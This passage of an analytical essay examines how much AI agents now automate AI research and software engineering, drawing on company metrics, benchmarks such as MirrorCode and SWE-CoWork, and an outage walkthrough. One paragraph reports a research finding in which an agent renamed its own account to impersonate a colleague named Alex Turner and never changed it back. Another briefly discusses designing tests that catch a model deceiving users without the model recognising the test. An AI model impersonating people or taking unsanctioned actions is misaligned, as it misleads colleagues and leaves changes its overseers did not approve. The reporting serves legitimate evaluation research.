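| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

The ablation described earlier involves all six categories. Someone decides that the two-point gain is worth explaining, designs the comparison, writes the script, launches the 25 runs, interprets the scores and tells the team. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code, and by August technical help and monitoring had also grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share.

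That last finding does not show that people still make the decisions, because token counts measure how much text an agent produces, and a decision takes few words. A researcher who asks an agent which of three experiments to run gets a paragraph back, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's own account of who sets its priorities is better evidence that people still decide.

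Epoch's automation levels measure how far AI has taken over each task, which a list of tasks doesn't show. Anthropic's index takes a similar approach. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is very close to AL4 on Epoch's scale. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

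OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts only the tasks that researchers delegated, while Anthropic's share is of all its research and development work. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that, agents would be finishing 23% of the whole. The standards also differ. If an agent does most of the work on a task and an engineer corrects it once, the task can count as led by Claude at Anthropic but would not count as a success at OpenAI.

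Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time. Suppose a team's week consists of 90 ten-minute log checks and one design problem that takes 85 hours. If Claude leads all the log checks and none of the design, it leads 99% of the tasks but only 15% of the time. Weighting by time is better for judging how much labour AI has replaced, because many short tasks can inflate a simple count, but it depends on accurate estimates of the hours.

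Claude generates some of the ratings, which is an obvious weakness, and an index with a threshold magnifies small errors near the line. If the automation levels of Anthropic's tasks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 of a level, a rater that scored tasks a fifth of a level too high would turn a true share of 18% into 26%. The threshold also magnifies real change. On the same curve, the share would rise from 1% to 26% if the average rose by about 1.2 levels, roughly from a model that helps to one that does large pieces under direction. That is still fast for six months, and rater bias could hardly produce the whole rise unless the bias itself grew.

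### The gap between benchmarks and company records

Naam's case against benchmark-based forecasts rests on the difference between benchmark and company results at 80% success. The benchmark results are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and are not direct METR measurements. The company results come from OpenAI's November report and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google describes the model and its test results. Naam also compares both companies with *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario that extrapolated METR's trend into a rapid takeover of AI research by AI.

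| Benchmark-based or forecast 80% horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon the index implies for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon the index implies for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's two length bands imply 16 minutes, which is close to the 12-minute figure. The two companies have different models and staff, so their similar results make it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's classifier produced the whole gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the real tasks employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

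Much of the argument since has been about what each side of the comparison includes. The table's first and last rows differ by a factor of about four only because they take the benchmark figure from different models. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that records from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do at work. That could explain the factor of four, but not the figure of 33, which compares each company's agents with the benchmark horizon of the same model. There is also little evidence to test the objection with, because Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative when it assessed the company's research speed in early November.

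Another objection is that the index may be the wrong measure. Any conversion from index scores to time horizons is based on models that have both, and for the newest models it extrapolates beyond the task lengths that METR has measured well. Kinniment and colleagues directly measured a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, about 12 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures, though the models aren't matched. This gap is smaller than the one Naam reports at 80% success, as one would expect if success declines more gradually with task length in company work than on benchmarks. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

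METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks, so somebody has usually shown that they can be done. Nobody does this for researchers' requests inside AI companies, and some of those are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to halve the running time of a script that is already as fast as it can be, or to find the bug behind a bad score when the idea itself was bad. An agent that correctly gives up on such a request may still count as having failed. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible and counted this way, no agent could reach 80% success.

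OpenAI's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much impossible tasks could matter. If a share `u` of tasks in each band is impossible, the agents' success rate on the rest is the measured rate divided by `1 − u`. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, October's 46% and 35% become 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon rises from 16 minutes to 44. If two-fifths are impossible, the horizon is about two and a half hours. The benchmark horizon behind Naam's 33 is between six and seven hours. Impossible tasks probably explain part of this gap, but they would have to make up more than half of what researchers delegate to explain all of it.

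METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's bands rest on estimates of human effort for work inside the company. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI might record a task that METR would call an hour long as 20 minutes. If insiders are three times as fast and a fifth of tasks are impossible, Naam's 33 would fall to about four. Both the threefold speed and the one-fifth share are modest guesses.

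What remains after such corrections should worry anyone who forecasts from benchmarks. Employees' requests are vaguer than benchmark instructions, the relevant facts are scattered across old code and colleagues' memories, and the result has to fit into existing work.

### What the gap does to a forecast

If company horizons stayed shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor, the forecast would only be delayed, as it is by a constant gap between fields. A factor of 33 would delay it by about 18 months, and a factor of four by about seven. Naam argues that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If so, no fixed delay would correct the forecast.

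The results by task length are consistent with Naam's account but don't prove it. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times, while the 80% horizon barely moved. But if the four underlying rates were each off by a single percentage point, the 80% horizon could have halved or quadrupled over those months. OpenAI could settle this by publishing success rates for tasks under an hour, the range where the 80% horizon falls.

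If agents are quickly getting better at long tasks they sometimes finish, but only slowly at finishing short ones nearly every time, the effect would differ by field. A low success rate is good enough where a failed attempt wastes only some computing and a program can detect the failure. For example, an agent that proves a given lemma one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one proof in 20 independent tries, and the proof assistant rejects the failed attempts. The real gain is smaller because agents' failures are often not independent. For this kind of work, the 50% horizon is close to the relevant measure. An engineer changing a live payment system doesn't get 20 tries, so automating that work requires reliability well above 80%.

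## Machine-learning research

A machine-learning project has six steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Agents now write and run code very well, but they do worse at deciding whether something is worth doing or what it means. The table shows all six steps for the ablation described earlier.

| Step | In the ablation | How a lab learns whether it went well |
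|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decide that a two-point gain is worth explaining | Months later, if the answer turns out to matter |
| Design the experiment | Decide which versions to train, and how many times | Sometimes never, since a poor design still produces numbers |
| Write the code | Add a switch that turns each change off | Within minutes, from tests |
| Run it | Launch 25 runs and restart any that crash | Within hours, from the logs |
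| Read the result | Work out whether two of the changes overlap | By running another experiment |
| Decide what to do next | Drop a change, test further or train a larger model | By paying for a bigger run |

Testing four changes by removing one at a time takes five versions, or 25 runs at five runs per version, but it misses any interaction between the changes. Testing every combination would catch interactions, but it takes 16 versions and 80 runs. Whether the extra 55 runs are worth the money depends on how likely the changes are to interact. A researcher who has seen similar changes interact before will have a view on that, but no quick check can confirm it.

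### Writing and running the code

In 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on the same machine-learning engineering problems with the same time budgets. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Margondai and colleagues, who take these figures from Stanford's AI Index, conclude that the length of the work determines who is ahead. This is probably because an agent could write a decent first solution while a person was still reading the code, but the person kept learning about the problem for days and the agents of 2024 mostly didn't.

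Humans seem to have little of that lead left on work that a program can score. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The optimisation tasks involve improving a measurable quantity, such as a program's speed or the quality of a small model trained on a fixed budget.

One such task is the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. METR uses a constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test models before release. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on strong speedrun results and on information from Anthropic, collected through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate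 AI research and development, but was uncertain.

Contests like the speedrun suit agents because every attempt is scored with one number. If an attempt takes ten minutes of computing, an agent can make 144 a day and keep whatever saves time, without knowing why it helped. But if one useless change in twenty looks like an improvement by chance, 144 useless changes will produce about seven false discoveries a day, so the agent has to rerun apparent improvements before building on them.

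Progress is less clear on unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark designed around such problems, which models tackle without external tools. AI companies haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that setup, which may explain the result. Epoch AI also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so it could easily have missed a real change of pace.

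Agents also monitor running experiments well, as their success rate on OpenAI's monitoring tasks shows. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day, according to The Rundown AI. Four agents can produce results faster than one person can read them carefully.

OpenAI has already had this trouble in mathematics. On 6 October it released a large batch of results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. A reader can point to the wrong line in a faulty proof, but an ablation may lead to a wrong conclusion without any mistake in the code or arithmetic, because the researcher trained too few copies of the model or compared the wrong versions.

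### Testing research judgment

METR's November update includes a few tasks that test research judgment more directly. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

Designing an evaluation involves most of the difficulties of designing any experiment. To test whether a model deceives its users, for example, METR would have to invent a situation in which deception would benefit the model, make it realistic enough that the model doesn't treat it as a test, and find a way to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. A design can fail at any of these points and still look impressive on paper, and while an experienced reader can often spot the flaw quickly, no program can.

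METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) draws the same distinction between a promising design and a usable one. A competent design might duplicate a test that METR already has or cost too much to build.

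How much we can conclude from "none" also depends on how many designs the staff read and how often they would accept one from a colleague. If METR's staff would use one in twenty of good researchers' ideas, a model exactly as good as those researchers would have a 36% chance of producing nothing useful in 20 attempts, and a chance of under 1% in 100. Faisal notes METR's warning that it has few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

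The other judgment task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR probably drew it from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments rated by people. METR (2026) lists that dataset among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September. Such arguments have no answer key, so a natural test is to compare the model's ratings with those of careful human readers.

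Machine-learning researchers use a skill central to philosophy, judging arguments, every time they read a result. For example, if an ablation shows that removing either of two overlapping changes alone leaves the score the same, someone might wrongly conclude that the two changes don't matter. A model that judges arguments poorly will make this kind of mistake even if it codes well.

The test may be harsh on models because they lose marks when their rating of a philosophical argument differs from the human consensus, even if they are right. Experiments can't settle these disagreements, though a further experiment sometimes can in machine learning. The test is also too easy in one respect, because it covers only judging finished arguments, while researchers also have to notice which arguments nobody has made yet.

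Neither task tests whether a model can choose a good research direction. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days, which is too short to learn whether a line of research would have succeeded six months later. That evidence has to come from inside the companies that build the models.

### Where the ideas come from

For its November report, OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers about their use of AI. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that the researchers' edge in ideas would last.

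If these accounts are right, agents went from contributing none of the ideas discussed to contributing to important ones between two versions of the same model. But two versions are too few to show a trend, and "helped" can mean many things. An agent has helped to generate an insight if it finds an odd pattern in hundreds of old training logs and a researcher then recognises the pattern as important. It has also helped if it proposes the whole idea and explains why it should work, but only in this second case has it done much of what people usually mean by having an idea.

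Researchers may also misremember where an idea came from. If an agent suggests twenty ideas and a researcher picks the one that works, the researcher may sincerely remember it as their own and forget the nineteen they rejected. In a sense, the choice was the valuable part. The interviewees could also overstate the agents' contribution, because OpenAI sells Codex and benefits from stories about what it can do. Their complaints about the agents' research judgment make it less likely that they were simply promoting the product.

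The kind of idea also matters. Clark describes a field in which people mostly scale up a working system and fix what breaks, which implies that insights about pretraining are ordinary work, unlike inventing the next transformer. On that view, Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra is direct evidence about whether AI can do the hardest work the field routinely needs. Someone who judges automation by whether it can invent new architectures will be less impressed.

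According to OpenAI, people there still decided as of September whether to scale up an idea. That decision depends partly on judgment and partly on money.

### Why a full-scale run is a different obstacle

Training a frontier model occupies a large share of a company's chips for weeks. If each run takes three weeks, the modest ablation with 25 runs would take almost a year and a half on the same chips at full scale, so researchers test their ideas on small models and scale up the ones that work. But some gains shrink as models grow, and some turn into losses, so researchers can only find out whether an idea works at large scale by doing a large run.

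A problem that requires hard thinking is a different kind of obstacle, because more thinking can overcome it. If one agent can't fix a bug, a company can set fifty on it overnight, paying only for the computing they use. Fifty agents can't make a three-week run finish sooner, and can only make it more likely that the run is worth doing.

More computing can make up for poor judgment when experiments are cheap. Suppose one in five of the ideas a good researcher picks will work, against one in twenty of those an agent picks. Out of 100 experiments, the researcher gets 20 successes and the agent gets five, so the agent needs 400 experiments to catch up. At $50 each, the extra 300 cost $15,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' coding agents cost more than that in a single day, with bills of up to $23,000. At $5 million each, the extra 300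 experiments cost $1.5 billion. An agent with mediocre judgment may therefore be good enough for research on small models but a poor choice for deciding what to train at full scale.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple model of how labour and experiments combine. Researchers look for "compute multipliers", improvements to algorithms that make a given amount of computing go further. Finding them takes both people's work and computing for tests. If the two matter about equally, then

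`rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)`

If computing power stays fixed, labour has to become four times as productive to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as productive to triple it. Gains from labour diminish but never stop, because in this model extra thought can always replace some experiments. Researchers can do this to some extent by designing smaller tests or reading old results more closely.

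The opposite assumption is that some experiments have no substitute. A ten-week project might consist of six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for runs. If the labour becomes ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2. With infinitely fast labour it would still take four weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5. Cotra's formula gives a speed-up of about 3.2 for the same tenfold gain in labour, with no upper limit as labour gets faster.

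Measured progress can't yet distinguish between these two models. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic have lately advanced at about twice their earlier pace, which is possible under either model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is evidence against the idea that experiments already limit the pace severely, but weaker evidence about what would happen if labour became a hundred times faster and the supply of chips didn't change.

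Agents can loosen the limit themselves. An agent that finds a way to train a model to the same quality with half the computing doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, and the NanoGPT Speedrun tests this skill. But agents also need chips, so a company with thousands of busy agents has to decide how to divide its computing between running the agents and running experiments.

As long as a lab can afford only a handful of full-scale runs a year, whoever chooses them best is very valuable. For now, that still seems to be an experienced person working with agents, but the cost of large runs does not by itself give people a lasting role.

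### A lasting barrier or a lag

The strongest reason to expect judgment to remain difficult for AI is the shortage of feedback. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can grade a million attempts overnight, as in coding. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A lab that makes 17 full-scale runs a year gets 17 outcomes to learn from, and would need centuries to collect as many as a coding model gets in a few minutes.

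People learn from the same few outcomes, and some become good at it. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many and still trail people on many evaluations. If research judgment depends on drawing the right lesson from a few expensive examples, people have an advantage that more training data of the usual kind won't erase.

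Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company records also supports a lasting gap. According to Faisal's account of the comparison, the gap has roughly tripled since June. But the comparison covers all the work that researchers delegate, including plain coding with vague instructions, so poor judgment is only one possible cause of the gap.

Those who expect a lag can point to the poor record of predictions of lasting human advantages. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles built to require fresh reasoning, and people who solve one typically need a couple of minutes. Frontier models scored under 5% when it came out in 2025, and Margondai and colleagues treated it as one of the more durable human leads. By November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Unfamiliar problems are therefore not a barrier in themselves, but each puzzle has a definite answer, so the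 result doesn't show that models can cope with problems nobody has an answer to.

The better evidence for a lag comes from tasks without an answer key. METR's ratings of models' evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, and Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on other hard-to-score tasks. The interviews at OpenAI also suggest improvement. These gains would be unlikely if training on checkable tasks taught models nothing about tasks that are harder to check.

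A large lab can also make part of research judgment checkable by using its records of many thousands of past experiments. It can hide the results, have a model predict which changes helped and by how much, and score the predictions with a program. A model trained this way could become good at guessing which of four changes matters before anyone runs the ablation, which is a large part of what experienced researchers contribute to the design step. The method wouldn't teach a model which questions are worth asking, because the records contain only the questions that somebody chose to ask. It also works best for small experiments and worst for full-scale runs, because labs have run many more small ones.

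The evidence favours a lag between models' skill at checkable work and their judgment, but doesn't show how long it will be. Two ratings a year apart on one kind of task can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment-laden tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". If the skills that models learn on checkable work carry over to judgment, it should keep improving, with a lag. If they carry over only in part, people will keep choosing the questions and the large runs long after agents do the rest of the work. Outsiders would first see the difference in small changes, such as METR's staff adopting an evaluation that a model designed, or OpenAI's researchers crediting an agent with an idea from start to finish.

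## Systems and infrastructure engineering

Systems engineers write new software, make existing software faster and keep it running for customers. Unlike researchers choosing a training run, they rarely have to wait months to learn whether their work succeeded. But the most reliable check is often the live system, where a mistake does real damage.

| Kind of work | A correct result | How engineers check it |
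|---|---|---|
| Writing software | The program does what its users need | They run tests of whatever behaviour somebody has written down |
| Making it faster | The program gives the same answers in less time or on fewer machines | They compare the answers and time both versions |
| Running it | The service recovers, no data disappears and the fault doesn't return | They watch the live service, sometimes for weeks |

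### Writing whole programs

Until recently, most coding benchmarks consisted of small repairs. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI built with METR and announced in April 2026, requires an agent to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original on any input and see the output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and compression. To pass, the new program must print exactly what the original prints in every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. It also scores the new program on a system that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't call it.

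Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The attempt technically failed because even the best versions missed one of 2,001 tests, an edge case in a command for editing dates. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June, solving 56% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

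In May, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a very similar job, rebuilding 200 programs that range from small command-line tools to the FFmpeg video software and the SQLite database. The result was very different, as no model fully rebuilt any of the programs. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of them.

Opus 4.7 therefore solved more than half of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench. Budget probably explains much of the difference. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per attempt on ProgramBench and had at most six hours, while an agent spent $2,600 and 19 days on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks. MirrorCode agents can also run the visible tests as they work, while ProgramBench hides all of its tests. A pass mark of 100% is also strict. A rebuilt program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 tests of a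 typical ProgramBench task only 46% of the time, assuming independent failures. The ProgramBench score of zero is weak evidence of what agents could do with more time and money.

The original code is public, so models may have memorised parts of it. Epoch can't rule this out, but agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised.

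A bigger reservation is that both benchmarks supply a working program that engineers can run to find out exactly what the new one should do, which they seldom have in practice. Yang and colleagues compare running it to asking a product manager what should happen in a particular case. In most projects, the product manager hasn't yet decided what should happen, or has told only one person.

Benchmarks of changes to existing code come closer to that situation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 human-checked problems from SWE-Bench, each with a written description of the bug. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether a change meets the standards of the people who maintain the code. These include things the request leaves out, such as fixing the same bug where it also occurs in neighbouring code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026)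 uses tasks such as billing and tax calculation from private codebases that the company licensed from businesses. In SWE-CoWork, described in Faisal's *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (2026), an agent joins a simulated software company and has to collect the requirements from its colleagues. The table gives the best score on each benchmark. The SWE-bench Verified score comes from Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog.

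| Benchmark | Where the requirements are | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | In a written problem report | 95.0% (June) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Partly in the request, partly implied by the code | 45.5% (October) |
| Real-SWE | In a request and one company's private code and rules | 38.8% (September) |
| SWE-CoWork | Scattered among 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes conflict | Under 8% (November) |

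Repairing a well-described bug in a public project is close to solved. Scores are lower on benchmarks whose requirements are harder to find, but those benchmarks also differ in other ways. FrontierCode's score is an average of marks on a rubric, with zero for any solution that breaks an essential rule, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one odd task can move its score by ten points. SWE-CoWork gives the clearest sign that missing information matters. The two top-scoring models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works but finished fewer than 8% of their assignments. Compounding explains some of that gap, since an agent that meets each of five or six independent requirements 63% of the time will meet all of them only 6% to 10% of the time.

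### Making software faster

An engineer who speeds up a program has to show that it still gives the same answers in less time, and a scoring program can check both. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, in which an agent rewrites the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that checks whether two networks have the same structure. The scorer first compares the new version's answers with the original's on many kinds of network, including empty ones. It then times both versions on random networks of 300 nodes, and the new one passes only if it is at least 5,000 times faster.

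KernelBench (2025) applies the same two checks to GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of AI models on graphics chips. GSO (2025) tests whether an agent can match speed improvements that engineers made to real codebases. Like the NanoGPT Speedrun, this work suits agents well because a program can score every attempt.

Choosing what to speed up is harder to score. If one function takes 20% of a service's running time, making it 5,000 times faster makes the whole service only 1.25 times faster. Engineers find the functions worth improving by profiling, or measuring where a running program spends its time, and the results depend on how customers use the program. A result on networks of 300 nodes may be of little use to a company whose networks have 30 million. In a benchmark, the function and the input are already chosen, so the agent's score doesn't measure how well it would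 choose them.

Making a program faster can also cause problems that timing it doesn't reveal. A program that stores old results for reuse runs faster but uses more memory, which can crash a server that was already nearly full. Such trade-offs are routine in inference and serving code, where agents succeed at only a quarter of OpenAI's tasks.

### Diagnosing incidents

Site reliability engineers prevent and repair incidents, which are unplanned failures in production. The first broad test of agents in this job was IBM's *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), a set of 102 scenarios from IT operations. Agents resolved 11.4% of the scenarios in reliability engineering.

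Artificial Analysis and IBM released a new version, *ITBench-AA* (2026), in May 2026. Its incidents happen in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines and restarts the parts that fail. All the frontier models scored below 50%. Tokenfeed, a news aggregator, lists Opus 4.7 at 47% and GPT-5.5 at 46%. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per incident, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%, so a long investigation may be a sign that an agent is lost.

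The 11.4% and 47% scores measure different things, so the rise between them doesn't directly show progress. The 2025 agents had to resolve the scenario. According to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, agents in the new version read a stored snapshot of the incident, including its alerts, events and a map of the services, and name the components responsible, but don't have to repair anything. The May scores are also dated, and models released since then would probably do better.

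OpenRCA, another benchmark from 2025, also tests the ability to find the root cause of a failure from recorded data, and it came with an agent built for the task. Researchers have since built many such specialised agents, which follow fixed procedures or use teams of models in assigned roles. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) compares five of them, including OpenRCA's, with four general-purpose agents such as Claude Code. According to the subtitle of *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), simple set-ups around a language model now "outdiagnose" the hand-crafted ones. If that holds up, diagnosis will improve with each new general model, without anyone having to build special tools.

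### One outage, step by step

Diagnosis is only part of responding to an incident, as the online shop's payment outage shows. At 14:02 an alert goes off because 8% of payments are failing. The payment team released a new version at 13:50, so an engineer suspects the release and restores the old version, but payments keep failing. The accounts service, which payments depend on, looks healthy because its processors are almost idle, but they are idle because every request is waiting for a database connection.

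The engineer then turns to the traces, which record each request's path between services. They lead from payments through accounts to the database, whose list of connections shows that the reporting job holds 190 of the 200 available.

Stopping the job would free the connections, but the job also moves completed payments from a queue to the finance ledger. It writes them in batches of a thousand, so up to 999 payments may exist only in its memory. If the engineer kills the job, those payments will never reach the ledger. The engineer can shut it down safely by making it stop taking new payments and letting it write its last batch first.

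Payments recover at 14:40, after 1,200 customers have seen an error. The accounts service still charged 150 of them, because it got a connection after the payment service had timed out. Retrying all 1,200 payments would charge those 150 people twice, and cancelling all 1,200 would leave them paying for orders that don't exist. The engineer has to compare each failed payment with the card company's records before retrying or cancelling it.

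| Step | What an agent has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The error rate and the time it rose | Nothing |
| Rule out the new release | The release log and the effect of the rollback | Permission to roll back |
| Follow the requests | Traces and logs from payments and accounts | Access to the database's list of connections |
| Find the cause | The name of the job that holds the connections | The other team's code and that morning's change to it |
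| Stop the job safely | The command that stops it | The fact that it is holding unsaved payments |
| Repair the failed payments | The list of customers who saw an error | The card company's records |

An agent working from a stored snapshot could get full marks by naming the reporting job, which is the fourth of these six steps. A live test that checked whether payments had recovered would also pass an agent that killed the job and lost 999 payments, unless the test checked the ledger too.

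Companies could supply most of the information that agents lack. With access to the other team's code, an agent would find the thousand-payment batches in seconds, probably sooner than an engineer who has never seen that code. To see the card company's records, it would need permission. The hardest information to supply is what nobody has written down, for instance that the job's safe shutdown command has been broken since the spring and that the team uses a workaround.

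### Why sandbox results carry over poorly

Most benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's mistakes can't hurt anyone. In production, agents encounter different faults, and their mistakes can have more serious consequences.

Some faults appear only when two requests touch the same data at almost the same instant. Suppose one request in a million triggers such a fault. A test that sends 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing it, while a service that handles 200 requests a second will hit it about 17 times a day. An engineer would need three million test requests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, assuming test requests collide as often as real ones.

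Because the failure is so rare, a repair is also hard to confirm. The service handles 720,000 requests an hour, so even if the repair did nothing, there is a 49% chance that the next hour will pass without a failure. An agent that reports success after watching the service for an hour therefore has very little evidence that the repair worked.

Actions in production can also have effects that outlast the agent's run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the company chat, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never changed the name back, and restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have done so either. The paper also notes that in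 some current frameworks a restarted agent can repeat completed actions, including payments.

They traced where the errors began in 95 failed runs. In 72% of the runs, the agents had come across evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions rather than operate software, and Claude did the annotation, so the percentages may not carry over to incidents. But the pattern is worrying for the payment outage, where the failed rollback is the sort of evidence that an agent has to notice and act on.

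Rare failures can outweigh the time an agent saves on routine incidents. Suppose an agent resolves incidents in ten minutes that take an engineer an hour, but one time in a hundred it deletes something that takes 100 hours to restore. Over a hundred incidents, it saves about 82 hours and loses 100. To break even, it could make such a mistake only about once in 120 incidents, a success rate of more than 99%.

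A company can limit the damage from a disaster by restricting what an agent may do. An agent with read-only access can diagnose a payment outage but not end it, while one that can also stop jobs can end the outage but might lose ledger entries. Many companies would let an agent stop jobs that they know are safe to stop and require a person's approval for the rest. This can keep engineers on call long after agents become better at diagnosis, because the approval guards against the worst case. Engineers can remove some of the risk by making actions reversible, for example by having a job record each payment in the ledger before taking it off the queue. Agents can do much of this work to prepare systems for their use.

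### How much a complicated codebase limits delegation

Many engineers think that the main limit on agents is the state of the code they have to change. The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, by an engineer who leads AI work at a legal-research company, builds the argument on a distinction that Fred Brooks drew in 1987. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as the syntax of a programming language. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. AI has made the accidental part cheap, but someone still has to understand a system before changing it safely. In a tangled system a small change can force edits in many places, and nobody may know all of them. According to this argument, the complexity of a codebase sets how much of the work engineers can hand over. (This limit applies to one codebase and isn't the same as a field's complexity ceiling.)

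The article cites a 2026 study of more than 300,000 AI-written changes to public code. Over 15% of them introduced at least one new problem, and nearly nine in ten of those problems were structural flaws that pass the tests but make the code harder to change later. Without a comparable figure for human-written changes, the study doesn't show that AI does worse than people, but it does show that these problems are accumulating. The article also cites METR's early 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on large projects they knew well. They expected AI tools to make them about a fifth faster, but the tools slowed them down by nearly as much. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weaker evidence about today's tools than about the ones it tested.

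More recently, Snorkel AI has used SlopCodeBench to track how code quality declines as agents keep working on the same program. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. GPT-6 Astra passes the core tests at about 69% of checkpoints but meets the strictest standard at only 16%. An agent that gets the main feature mostly right can still leave a program that becomes harder to work on.

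One counterargument is that agents now rewrite very large codebases. Anthropic (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a co-founder of the JavaScript runtime Bun, used Claude to translate Bun from Zig into Rust. The agents produced a million lines in under two weeks, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old one. The work cost about $165,000 at API prices, and Anthropic estimates that a migration of this size would once have taken four years and cost $3 million to $4 million. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, turned a Python tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend.

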